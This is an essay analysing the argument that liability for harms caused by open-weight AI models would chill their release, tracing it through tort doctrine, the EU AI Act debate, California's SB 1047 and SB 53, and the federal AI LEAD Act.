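# The chilling-effect objection to liability for open model release

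## The argument and the law it concerns

The chilling-effect objection to liability for open model release is that some people and companies would stop publishing AI models if they had to pay for harm that others do with them. Its proponents expect academics, startups and hobbyists to stop first, leaving the field to the largest companies. They made the argument against the European Union's draft AI Act in 2022 and against California's bill SB 1047 in 2024.

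Suppose a university group of six people has trained a language model on a grant of computing time and plans to post it on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish and download models. Before they post it, the university's lawyer wants to know whether the university would have to pay damages if a stranger downloaded the model, removed its safeguards and used it to hurt somebody.

### What the releaser gives up

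The group would be uploading the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition under which the releaser need not publish the training data or the code, and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The usual alternative is an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

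Open release is an odd fit for liability law, for three reasons. First, the releaser often earns nothing from what other people do with the model, so that use brings in no income to pay for accidents. Second, the releaser cannot supervise that use, because people can run the model unseen on private machines. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that commercial hosting services know which models their customers run and could help with monitoring. Third, the releaser cannot take the weights back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a developer who later finds a flaw can publish a patch but cannot make anyone install it. Malicious users have good reason not to install it, and they can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The university group therefore has to take any precautions before the upload.

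### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to a Lawfare article on AI developers, a company or person owes this duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. So a disclaimer in a model's licence may bind the people who download the model, but not a stranger whom one of them injures.

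American courts have a rough formula for reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the injury and L its gravity. Suppose $30,000 of testing and repair would cut the chance of a $10 million injury from 1% to 0.5%. That removes $50,000 of expected harm, so a group that skips the work is negligent. If the group does the work and the injury happens anyway, it owes nothing, provided the court agrees with this calculation.

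Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting, where the owner or the blaster pays even after taking reasonable precautions. Under such a rule, the careful group still faces a 0.5% chance of owing $10 million, or $50,000 in expected damages (the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount). A company selling access to the same model to a million customers could recover that by charging each of them five cents more, but the university group has no customers to charge.

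In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because strict liability may lead developers to withhold models worth releasing. It makes them pay for all the harm their models do, even though much of the benefit goes to other people. Negligence lets courts take those benefits to others into account.

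Product liability makes suppliers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. Ramakrishnan notes that one of its main tests for a defective design, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, comes close to negligence, although product liability is often described as strict. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal trial court held that a commercial chatbot was one. The standard American statement of the rule covers anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", and a university that gives model weights away could argue that it is not in that business.

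The group should not assume it is immune merely because the model is free. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces that assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited theory under which charities escaped paying for the harm they did. The answer to the lawyer's question is therefore "possibly", and would be even if no legislature had ever passed a law about AI.

### Liability and regulatory fines

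Liability differs from regulatory fines, though public debate often conflates the two. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a required test even if the model has hurt nobody, and the state keeps the money. A damages claim needs an injured person, who must link the injury to the defendant and who receives any award. Regulators usually publish their requirements in advance, and the statute usually caps the fine. In a negligence case, the court decides afterwards what care was reasonable, and compensation depends on the size of the harm.

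Liability and regulation overlap. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and a cautious university may fear either. But if a group decides against releasing a model because of the paperwork a licensing scheme requires, that is poor evidence of how the threat of damages would affect releases.

### Robots, then models

The worry is older than today's open-weight models. In *Robotics & The Law*, Ryan Calo (2009) corrected readers who thought he wanted total immunity for makers of personal robots because anything less would chill innovation. He wanted immunity only from certain kinds of claim. Calo (2011) worked out the full argument in *Open Robotics*.

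Calo wrote about open robots, which have no fixed purpose, run anyone's software and have parts that their owners can change. If the owner of a closed robot, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, rebuilds it to play a game in traffic and an accident follows, the manufacturer has the familiar defence that the owner altered the product. That defence is weaker for the maker of an open robot, who intends owners to alter it, and a court might even count the capacity for modification against the manufacturer. It is also hard to find out whether the hardware, the operating system or a third party's program caused an accident. Calo predicted that investors who could not foresee their liability would back closed machines with limited functions, or not invest at all.

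Calo did not think plaintiffs had to win for this to happen. American gun makers, he observed, had faced suits over what other people did with guns, and the cost of fighting them threatened the industry whether or not the claims had merit. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers broad protection from such suits. Calo proposed narrower protection for makers of open robots. They would be immune from suits over the owner's chosen use, third-party software or physical alterations, but still liable for negligent design of the platform itself. Owners would perhaps carry insurance.

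The points about modification and misuse apply to model weights almost unchanged, but the rest apply less well. Calo based his case on physical injury because American courts had largely shielded software makers from claims for purely financial loss. A language model usually causes physical harm only through what a person or another machine then does. His account was also a forecast, since no court had yet ruled on an injury caused by a general-purpose robot.

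Alex Engler, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, brought the argument to AI models in an August 2022 article for Brookings, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, had proposed risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for developers of general-purpose AI, including open-source models. Engler wrote that this would create "legal liabilities, and thus a chilling effect". He argued that national regulators might interpret the Act harshly, and that a company whose product had gone disastrously wrong might sue the open-source developers whose model it had built on.

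Only the second is liability in the sense used here. Such a suit would have needed a legal basis beyond the draft's requirements, though a breach of the Act might well have strengthened it. Engler's criticism of the draft's exemptions is stronger. One exemption covered models used only for research, which does little for people who want others to build on their work. Another covered developers who banned misuse and prevented it, but developers who release a model openly cannot prevent misuse once the weights are out.

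Engler feared for projects such as BLOOM and for EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. BLOOM is a language model covering 46 human languages that over 900 researchers had built with Hugging Face on a French government supercomputer. Engler argued that if such groups withdrew, the public would know less about how these models work and large companies would have more say over them. He named no group that had held back a model because of the draft.

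Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter, and VentureBeat reported the exchange. Engler explained that he would exempt publishing a model but regulate any dangerous use of it. Bender allowed that companies selling products might carry the responsibility in many cases, but she asked what would happen when private individuals download a model and use it to flood online spaces with toxic content. In that case, there is no company downstream to hold responsible. Engler replied that developers could still release their models outside the EU, and that malicious users could still use a model that met every requirement. Those are good reasons to doubt that European rules on release would prevent much misuse, but they do not settle who should compensate the victims.

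### The objection in five premises

Put in general form, the argument runs as follows.

1. The proposed rule raises the releaser's exposure above what existing law already imposes.
2. Small releasers cannot bear the added exposure, insure against it or recover it in a price.
3. They therefore stop releasing models.
4. Large companies gain from their absence.
5. Society loses more from the missing models than it gains from the harm prevented.

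Testing whether a rule raises developers' legal exposure requires comparing its text with the law it would change, then examining suits, settlements and legal bills. A rule that merely restates the duty of reasonable care adds little exposure. Ramakrishnan observes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which open model the attacker used, whereas a developer offering access through an API can keep logs. In such cases open release may expose a developer to less liability than closed access would, a difficulty for the objection that its proponents rarely discuss.

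Insurers' quotes would be the best evidence on whether small releasers can bear the risk. Affordable cover or a sponsor willing to pay claims would count against premise 2, while a general refusal to insure open releases would support it. Small releasers differ considerably, though. A hobbyist with no savings is judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay what a court might award, and may worry less about a $10 million claim than a university with an endowment does.

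Testing the claim that liability stops groups from releasing models requires knowing when they stopped and why. A drop in releases after a rule takes effect, larger where the rule applies than elsewhere, would support the claim, especially if the groups concerned named liability as the reason at the time. Groups that kept releasing under the rule would count against it. Predictions by the rule's opponents are weak evidence either way, and groups may stop for other reasons, such as cost. In 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, Engler wrote in a Brookings article that training one general-purpose model cost many millions of dollars, and that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, might be turning away from language models.

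Market shares and prices are evidence of whether large companies gain from liability. They might not, since some of them also publish open weights and would be much richer defendants. The objection does not need the premise that they gain, because losing useful models would be a loss even if nobody profited.

The argument depends on premise 5, which is the hardest to test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. In early 2024 they found too little research to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. They were writing about models from the generation of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. By 2026 Ramakrishnan described models that arguably find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so even a reassuring estimate from 2024 would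 be weak evidence about the risk from current models.

### Chilling, deterrence and doubt

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal consequences. The idea comes from American free-speech law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that critics of officials may withhold even true criticism because they doubt they can prove it in court or fear the expense of trying. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) takes the standard account from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who in 1978 distinguished "benign deterrence" of unlawful conduct from "invidious chilling" of conduct the law protects.

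Liability has a chilling effect if the university group has done all the testing a reasonable developer would do and the lawyer still blocks the release. If the group has done no testing, a blocked release means liability has worked as intended, and some supporters of liability reply to the objection that its purpose is to stop dangerous releases. Outsiders can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the model never appears. A count of missing releases therefore cannot by itself show that liability has a chilling effect.

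Penney also reports that scholars who examined the empirical basis for chilling claims in speech law found it weak. Penney argues that chilling changes how people act as well as silencing them. For example, a developer might offer an API instead of releasing weights, and anyone counting withdrawals has to decide how to classify such cases.

Even where chilling is real, it can have two different causes. The lawyer may be confident that the university would lose and that the damages would ruin it, or may have no idea what a court would regard as reasonable care for an open model. In the invented example, a one-in-five chance that a court would wrongly find the careful group negligent exposes it again to $10,000 in expected damages, before legal fees. Economists who model uncertain standards find that doubt alone can make people too cautious. A cap on damages or cheap insurance would help with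 ruinous awards. Legal uncertainty calls for a clear standard of care or a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions.

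## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models test them and guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed a heavily amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many of the best-known complaints about the bill's effect on open release predate the last big amendments in mid-August. Some of these complaints were right about an earlier draft but no longer applied to the bill that reached the governor.

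### The February and August texts

The bill began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Both houses passed a later version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, or similar performance; no minimum cost | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
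| Critical harm | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting alone in ways that would be criminal for a human; threats of similar severity | Much the same, with mass casualties added to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct categories; harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count |
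| Duties before release | Certify, on pain of perjury, that one can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability; otherwise install safeguards, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains | Test the model, keep records, take reasonable care over safeguards, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remains |
| Derivative models | The original developer guards against misuse of every modified copy | The original developer takes reasonable care over derivatives; anyone who fine-tunes past the threshold above becomes a developer too |
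| Shutdown | Unclear whether downloaded copies count | Only copies the developer controls |
| Who could sue | The Attorney General, for court orders (including deletion of the model), damages for people harmed, and penalties | The Attorney General, for court orders, damages (including punitive damages), and penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

Wiener (2024) wrote in July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that no model then available to the public had taken 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train.

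The February version of the bill could have covered small developers through its performance test. As computing got cheaper, a startup might eventually have matched the largest models of 2024 for a few million dollars, and the bill would then have applied to it. By June, Wiener had dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum training cost.

The duties in the February version of the bill were close to unworkable for anyone planning to publish the weights of a very large model. The developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities, including any that outside experts could bring out only by fine-tuning. A developer who could not had to install reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a catastrophe. But people who download weights can remove the safeguards, as Seger and colleagues had pointed out the year before.

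Later drafts asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, and the August amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the change on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Models can behave unexpectedly, he wrote, and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin's list includes several other concessions to open-source developers:

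- People who spend less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model have no duties, and no agency can lower that figure.
- A developer answers for a catastrophe only if its model caused it or "materially enabled" it. If the attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the developer is not responsible.
- Compliance statements no longer carry the penalty of perjury.
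- The Frontier Model Division, a proposed new agency that would have charged developers fees, disappears.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the scheme, and the seat remained in the final text.

The final bill's definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the case people worried about most, in which somebody spends $1,000 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. A court might well have rejected that reading, because the bill directed courts to construe it liberally and required developers to plan for "post-training modifications", which expressly included removing safeguards. The Attorney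 General could also have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, even if the altered copy was not a derivative.

### How much liability the bill added

Wiener repeatedly said that the bill created less liability than already existed. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that California law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. He had rejected proposals for automatic liability and for letting any member of the public sue. In July he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing law.

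That comparison is true of the bill taken alone, but the bill would have added to existing duties and let injured people keep every claim they already had. A developer of a covered model would therefore have faced the same lawsuits as before plus a new plaintiff, the Attorney General, who could have sought punitive damages. The Attorney General could also have gone to court before any harm occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), written in support of the bill, gives the example of an order to fix an egregious vulnerability.

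SB 1047 might also have made lawsuits under existing law easier to win, since a breach of the bill could have served as evidence of negligence. The bill would have made developers publish a safety protocol and keep detailed test records, and a victim's lawyer could have compared the two. It would also have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users, so a developer could not have used a model's licence to escape that liability.

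Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in open-source AI developers, erred in the other direction by understating developers' existing liability. It told Wiener that this liability was limited because contracts govern most software use, and it cited a California ruling that bars some negligence claims for purely financial loss. But the bill mainly concerned deaths and physical destruction, and most victims would have been strangers who had signed no contract governing the software.

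On balance, the bill would have raised the legal exposure of developers who spent over $100 million on a model, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Most of the increase would have come from enforcement, because developers largely already had the duty of care that the bill set out.

### The opponents' case and the replies

Critics objected to the "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote in a *Fortune* opinion article that it would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would not build on software that somebody else might delete. Opponents in Congress took up her article. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same point about entrepreneurs in a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

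Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example through open release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told Li the same in an open letter. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, noting that in the draft's definition of a shutdown, the words "controlled by a developer" limited only the derivatives, so the duty appeared to extend to every covered model, wherever it was.

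The firm's reading was probably wrong, though the ambiguity it had found was real. The June draft defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, so a downloaded copy counted as a derivative and fell outside the duty unless the developer controlled it. The final text removed the ambiguity by applying "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well. The February wording had been less clear than the June draft, because it referred to copies in the possession of "a person", which could have meant only the developer or anyone at all.

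Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, focused on uncertainty about what the law required in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He argued that developers could not swear to the size of harms that leading researchers disagreed about. He predicted that some would hire expensive lawyers and others would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". Andreessen Horowitz likewise expected the threat of perjury charges to have a chilling effect. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath and that an honest mistake about a model's risks would not qualify, but he later removed the perjury provision.

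Ng also worried that a developer might take what seemed like reasonable precautions, and that years later a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they had not been reasonable. The amendments did not remove this worry. The final text listed four factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers, and called them "relevant but not conclusive". A developer who matched the industry's best practice would have had good evidence of reasonable care, but no safe harbour.

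Existing negligence law carries the same risk of judgment in hindsight and gives less guidance about AI, so Wiener could fairly claim that the bill made the law clearer. Andreessen Horowitz could also fairly say that courts would need years to settle what the new terms meant, and it expected this uncertainty to "create a chilling effect in the short-term". Both could be right, since a new statute can unsettle people for some years until courts interpret it.

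The complaint closest to the general objection came from Li, who wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable whenever somebody misused a model, and that no developer can predict every use. Lofgren concluded that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." A joint letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared open models to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. EleutherAI, one of the groups Engler had feared for in 2022, was now making the objection itself, but the letter mentions no model that any of the three organizations would have withheld.

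Marcus replied to Li that the bill did not ask developers to predict every use. It required reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters, not complete success in preventing them. The ransom note is far too small a harm to count, and an ordinary word processor adds next to nothing to a criminal's ability to cause a large one. A developer would have been liable only if the Attorney General showed that it had broken one of the bill's duties, not merely because misuse occurred.

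Marcus and Wiener also stressed that those duties were familiar. The largest developers had already promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models for such dangers. In Fortune (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" that would encourage safety research. These points do not fully answer Lofgren's objection. A company may be willing to test a model that it keeps on its own servers, where it can correct mistakes, but still hesitate to publish weights if a court may later examine what strangers did with them. Wiener's reply to Lofgren discussed the shutdown duty and the bill's scope at length but did not address her prediction about downstream liability.

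### Four releasers under the final text

The disagreements become easier to judge with particular people in mind.

SB 1047 imposes no duty on a student who fine-tunes a small open model on medical questions and posts the result, because neither the original model nor the student's version takes anywhere near 10^26 operations or $100 million to train. Even in July 2024, the student could have used Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's open Llama models, without coming under the bill. Meta had trained that model from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz listed it among three models that exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

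A startup that trains its own model for $5 million also has no duties under the bill. The two thresholds imply a price of 10^18 operations per dollar, so $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the compute threshold. If computing became twenty times cheaper, the startup could reach 10^26 operations on the same budget, but it would still be $95 million below the cost threshold. If the model injures someone, the startup can face a negligence claim, just as it could without the bill.

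A startup that downloaded a covered model and spent $200,000 adapting it for law firms would not have had a developer's duties under SB 1047. A company became a "developer" only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one above a spending threshold, which the final bill set at a minimum of $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, but this misread even the draft it was criticising. The bill's ban on shifting liability by contract would also have protected the startup, because the company that released the original model could not have made the startup pay for that company's own violations.

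The fourth releaser is a company that spends $150 million on computing to train a model and then publishes the weights. It bears all the duties. Before training begins, it must have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut down the copies it controls, and a written safety protocol, which it publishes with sensitive passages removed. Before release, it must test the model and take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives will cause a catastrophe. From 2026, it needs a yearly outside audit, and it must report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

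If a stranger then removes the safeguards and uses the model to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid, a company that tested thoroughly and had good reason to think the model safe to publish owes nothing under the bill. If the company skipped the tests and this contributed to the disaster, the maximum penalty is 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30%, or $45 million, for a later one. Wiener called such penalties "extremely modest", and they are small compared with the damage. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap and which could have been many times larger.

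Open release would have made it harder for this company to show reasonable care, because it could not have relied much on safeguards that downloaders can remove. It would have needed evidence that the model was not dangerous even after fine-tuning, or that the model added little to what attackers could already do. Such evidence might not exist for a sufficiently capable model, in which case the bill would have forbidden the release. Some supporters would say the bill was then working as intended.

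The usual form of the objection, that liability would drive out academics, hobbyists and small startups, fails against the bill's final text, which exempted them unless they spent more than $100 million on one model or $10 million on modifying one. Two arguments remain that do not depend on the 2024 exemptions. One is that the thresholds would change, and the other is that small developers would suffer from what large ones did in response.

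### Thresholds that could move

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face warned that the Frontier Model Division would have wide freedom to change the compute threshold from 2027. Even if the threshold stayed the same, they expected startups, researchers and universities to pass it soon as computing power grew. Andreessen Horowitz added that the computation used to train AI models was growing about fourfold every year.

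The $100 million floor largely resolves this concern. A model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor, so an agency could have cut the compute threshold to almost nothing without covering a model that cost $99 million. The Assembly committee noted in June that only new legislation could change the floor, which would also have risen with inflation. The critics were right about fine-tuning, though, because the June draft let the Division choose the compute threshold for modified models and set no minimum cost. The August amendments closed that gap with the $10 million floor.

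Wiener's claim that startups were exempt was nevertheless too broad. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several of its AI startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. A startup could raise that much over several years without spending it all on one model, but one that did spend that much on a single training run would have had the same duties as Google.

Li raised a similar point about universities. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but said they would cross it if governments funded public research on the scale she wanted. She was right about private universities such as her own. A public university might have been exempt even above the threshold, because the bill's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it left out government bodies. Either way, a university with over $100 million to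 spend on one model could presumably afford to test it.

### Losing access to other people's models

The second argument, that the bill would reduce small developers' access to large models, is harder to dismiss. Most small developers download large models whose training somebody richer has paid for. Lofgren wrote that smaller companies have advanced models only because bigger ones make them available, and that the bill "would reduce this practice". While Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, said it would "limit startups' access to advanced models" and make them more dependent on proprietary systems. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had predicted in June "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

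The exemptions don't solve this problem, because students and startups could be exempt from every duty and still have no new models to download. The argument also doesn't assume that releasers are too poor to bear liability. Meta could afford lawyers, insurance and probably the damages, but it might still have stopped publishing its largest models because it earned little direct income from other people's use of them to offset the risk.

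The argument depends on a prediction about a handful of companies, and the opponents offered little evidence for it. Lofgren's one example was Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in Europe. She attributed the decision to Europe's "precautionary rules", so by her own account it shows a company avoiding regulation, and it is little evidence of how companies respond to the risk of paying damages. The R Street letter criticized a draft that, it said, would have required developers to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models, which is a much stricter standard than reasonable care.

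Supporters had no evidence about future releases either. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's view that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. It cited the $10 million threshold and the limit to models the developer controls. Those changes protect people who modify models, but they give only modest reassurance to a company deciding whether to publish a $150 million model.

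Wiener said in MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) that developers would not be responsible if somebody turned their open model into what was effectively a different one. The bill came close to providing this for modifications costing over $10 million, because it treated whoever made them as a developer too. But misuse was more likely to come from cheaper modifications, and for those the original developer would have had to rely on the rules about causation or on the drafting mistake.

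At least at first, small developers could have lost access only to models larger than any that were public at the time. Every open model available in the summer of 2024 could have stayed online without its developer having any obligations under the bill. How much the loss of newer models would have hurt small developers depends on how fast those models improved and on whether companies outside California's reach would have released similar ones.

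### The veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mainly criticised the bill for regulating models by size and cost. Newsom wrote that covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models could be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing even the most basic tasks, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. The message mentions neither open source nor liability.

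Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a disaster and that safety protocols were necessary. But he wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and that could keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's veto message partly overlaps with the opponents' case. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public, Lofgren had asked for better evidence, and Li had also called the threshold arbitrary. But the message's main argument runs against the chilling-effect objection. Newsom treated the size threshold as the bill's principal defect, although it kept students, hobbyists and nearly all startups out of the bill. A law that fully followed his reasoning might have covered a small model trained on dangerous biological data, and perhaps the university group that built it. Wiener complained after the veto that the message faulted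 the bill both for doing too little and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

Lofgren welcomed the veto, but it is weak evidence that the objection was sound, or even that the objection persuaded Newsom. He may have had it in mind and chosen not to say so. He did appoint Li to a group of experts advising the state on what to do next.

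### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year, a narrower bill about disclosure. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, contrasted it with SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harm their systems caused. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. The Attorney General can seek fines from a large developer that fails to publish what the law requires or breaks its own published commitments.

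SB 53 left out the SB 1047 provisions that had provoked the dispute over open release. It does not let the Attorney General claim damages when a model contributes to a disaster, or bar developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company that releases weights in California must explain its precautions to the public, but ordinary negligence law still determines whether it is liable for harm others cause with them.

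## Later American bills on liability for downstream harm

SB 53 left downstream harm to ordinary negligence law. Members of Congress have since proposed adding to that law, while the White House and some Illinois legislators have proposed cutting it back. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in federal court under a form of product liability. The bill covers much more than chatbots, though its findings mention teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and an AI system as nearly any software that helps somebody predict or decide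 something. It has no compute threshold, minimum cost or exemption for open-source models. Developers can be individuals, unincorporated groups or government bodies, so the bill would reach the public universities that SB 1047 may have left out.

AI LEAD would also cover smaller harms than SB 1047, which covered only catastrophes. One person could sue over an injury, a damaged laptop, lost money, a ruined reputation or emotional distress.

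Under the bill, a victim could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an explicit promise about it. The bill would also impose strict liability for systems that were defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed them.

The bill leaves unclear how much this differs from negligence. In design cases, the victim must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which makes the test resemble negligence. But the bill ties that requirement to the claim for careless design, and it never defines the "defective condition" that triggers strict liability. Courts might apply the requirement to both claims, or only to the claim for careless design. If they chose the second reading, a university group that had done all the testing anyone could reasonably ask might still have to pay. Leake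 & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the bill also excuses victims from proving that a better design existed if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable", without defining that term.

### How AI LEAD would treat open models

The bill never mentions open models, but several provisions would affect them differently from models behind an API. The most important exempts a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but only if the developer neither authorised the change nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Most open releasers authorise modification in the licence. Even a releaser whose licence forbids removing the safeguards could hardly claim that their removal was unforeseeable, since researchers have warned about it for years. Calo foresaw the same difficulty for makers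 of open robots.

The student who posts a fine-tuned medical model would have been exempt under SB 1047 but is probably a developer under AI LEAD, because AI LEAD counts fine-tuning as part of design. If the model recommends a dangerous dose and somebody takes it, that person could argue that the student should have tested the model on dosage questions or warned people not to rely on it. The group that trained the original model could not easily blame the student's changes, because it expected people to make them, but it could still argue that nothing was wrong with its own design.

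The student would benefit from stating the model's intended use. Anyone who deliberately misuses a system, contrary to its intended use, becomes liable as if they had developed it. If the developer names no intended use, courts infer one from the target market and how the developer distributed the system. Disclaimers would help much less, because the bill makes licence terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for the harms it covers, and standard open-source licences disclaim liability almost entirely.

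The bill would give businesses that use open models a new reason for caution. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can recover from the deployer, meaning the person or business using the model. Suppose a clinic uses the student's model, a patient wins $500,000, and the student has $2,000 in the bank. The clinic could owe the whole award, with a right to reimbursement from a student who cannot pay. If the clinic had bought access from a rich company instead, the court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case on request, as long as the company was a party and the clinic had not modified or misused the model. The bill could therefore push businesses away from models made by hobbyists and small groups, even if those developers had too little money to be deterred by damages and kept releasing models.

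The bill would also apply to every suit filed after enactment, even over a model released years earlier. People who posted weights in 2023 would face a new liability and could do nothing to reduce it. Victims would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, no matter how long ago the model was released. (Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make releasers of frontier weights strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes, but only for five years after release.) Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent before making a system available in the United States, which is an awkward condition for anyone posting weights on a website accessible worldwide.

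### Public Knowledge's objection

Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that works on internet policy, made the chilling-effect objection to the bill directly. Its *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, could treat an occasional wrongful-death suit as a nuisance, but that small teams of engineers experimenting with open models would face the same legal exposure, often without the money or insurance to defend themselves. The group expected that only developers who could afford liability would build AI, and that others "would likely refuse to release open-source models".

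It overstated the bill's severity in two places. It stated that developers must prove they had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, but the bill puts the burden of proof on the victim. It also said that open-source developers could be strictly liable for unforeseeable uses, whereas the bill limits strict liability to reasonably foreseeable use and misuse. It was more accurate about warnings, since a good warning defeats a claim for failure to warn but may not defeat strict liability.

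The main point still holds despite these errors. AI LEAD imposes the same liability on a student as on OpenAI, even though the student has far fewer resources. But Public Knowledge named no developer who would withhold a model, so its prediction about releases is only an inference from that difference in resources.

The group also argued that existing product liability law may already cover harm from AI. If so, the bill adds less exposure than the group feared, at least for companies that sell their models. AI LEAD would change more for a university that gives weights away, because the university could no longer argue that it is not in the business of selling or distributing products.

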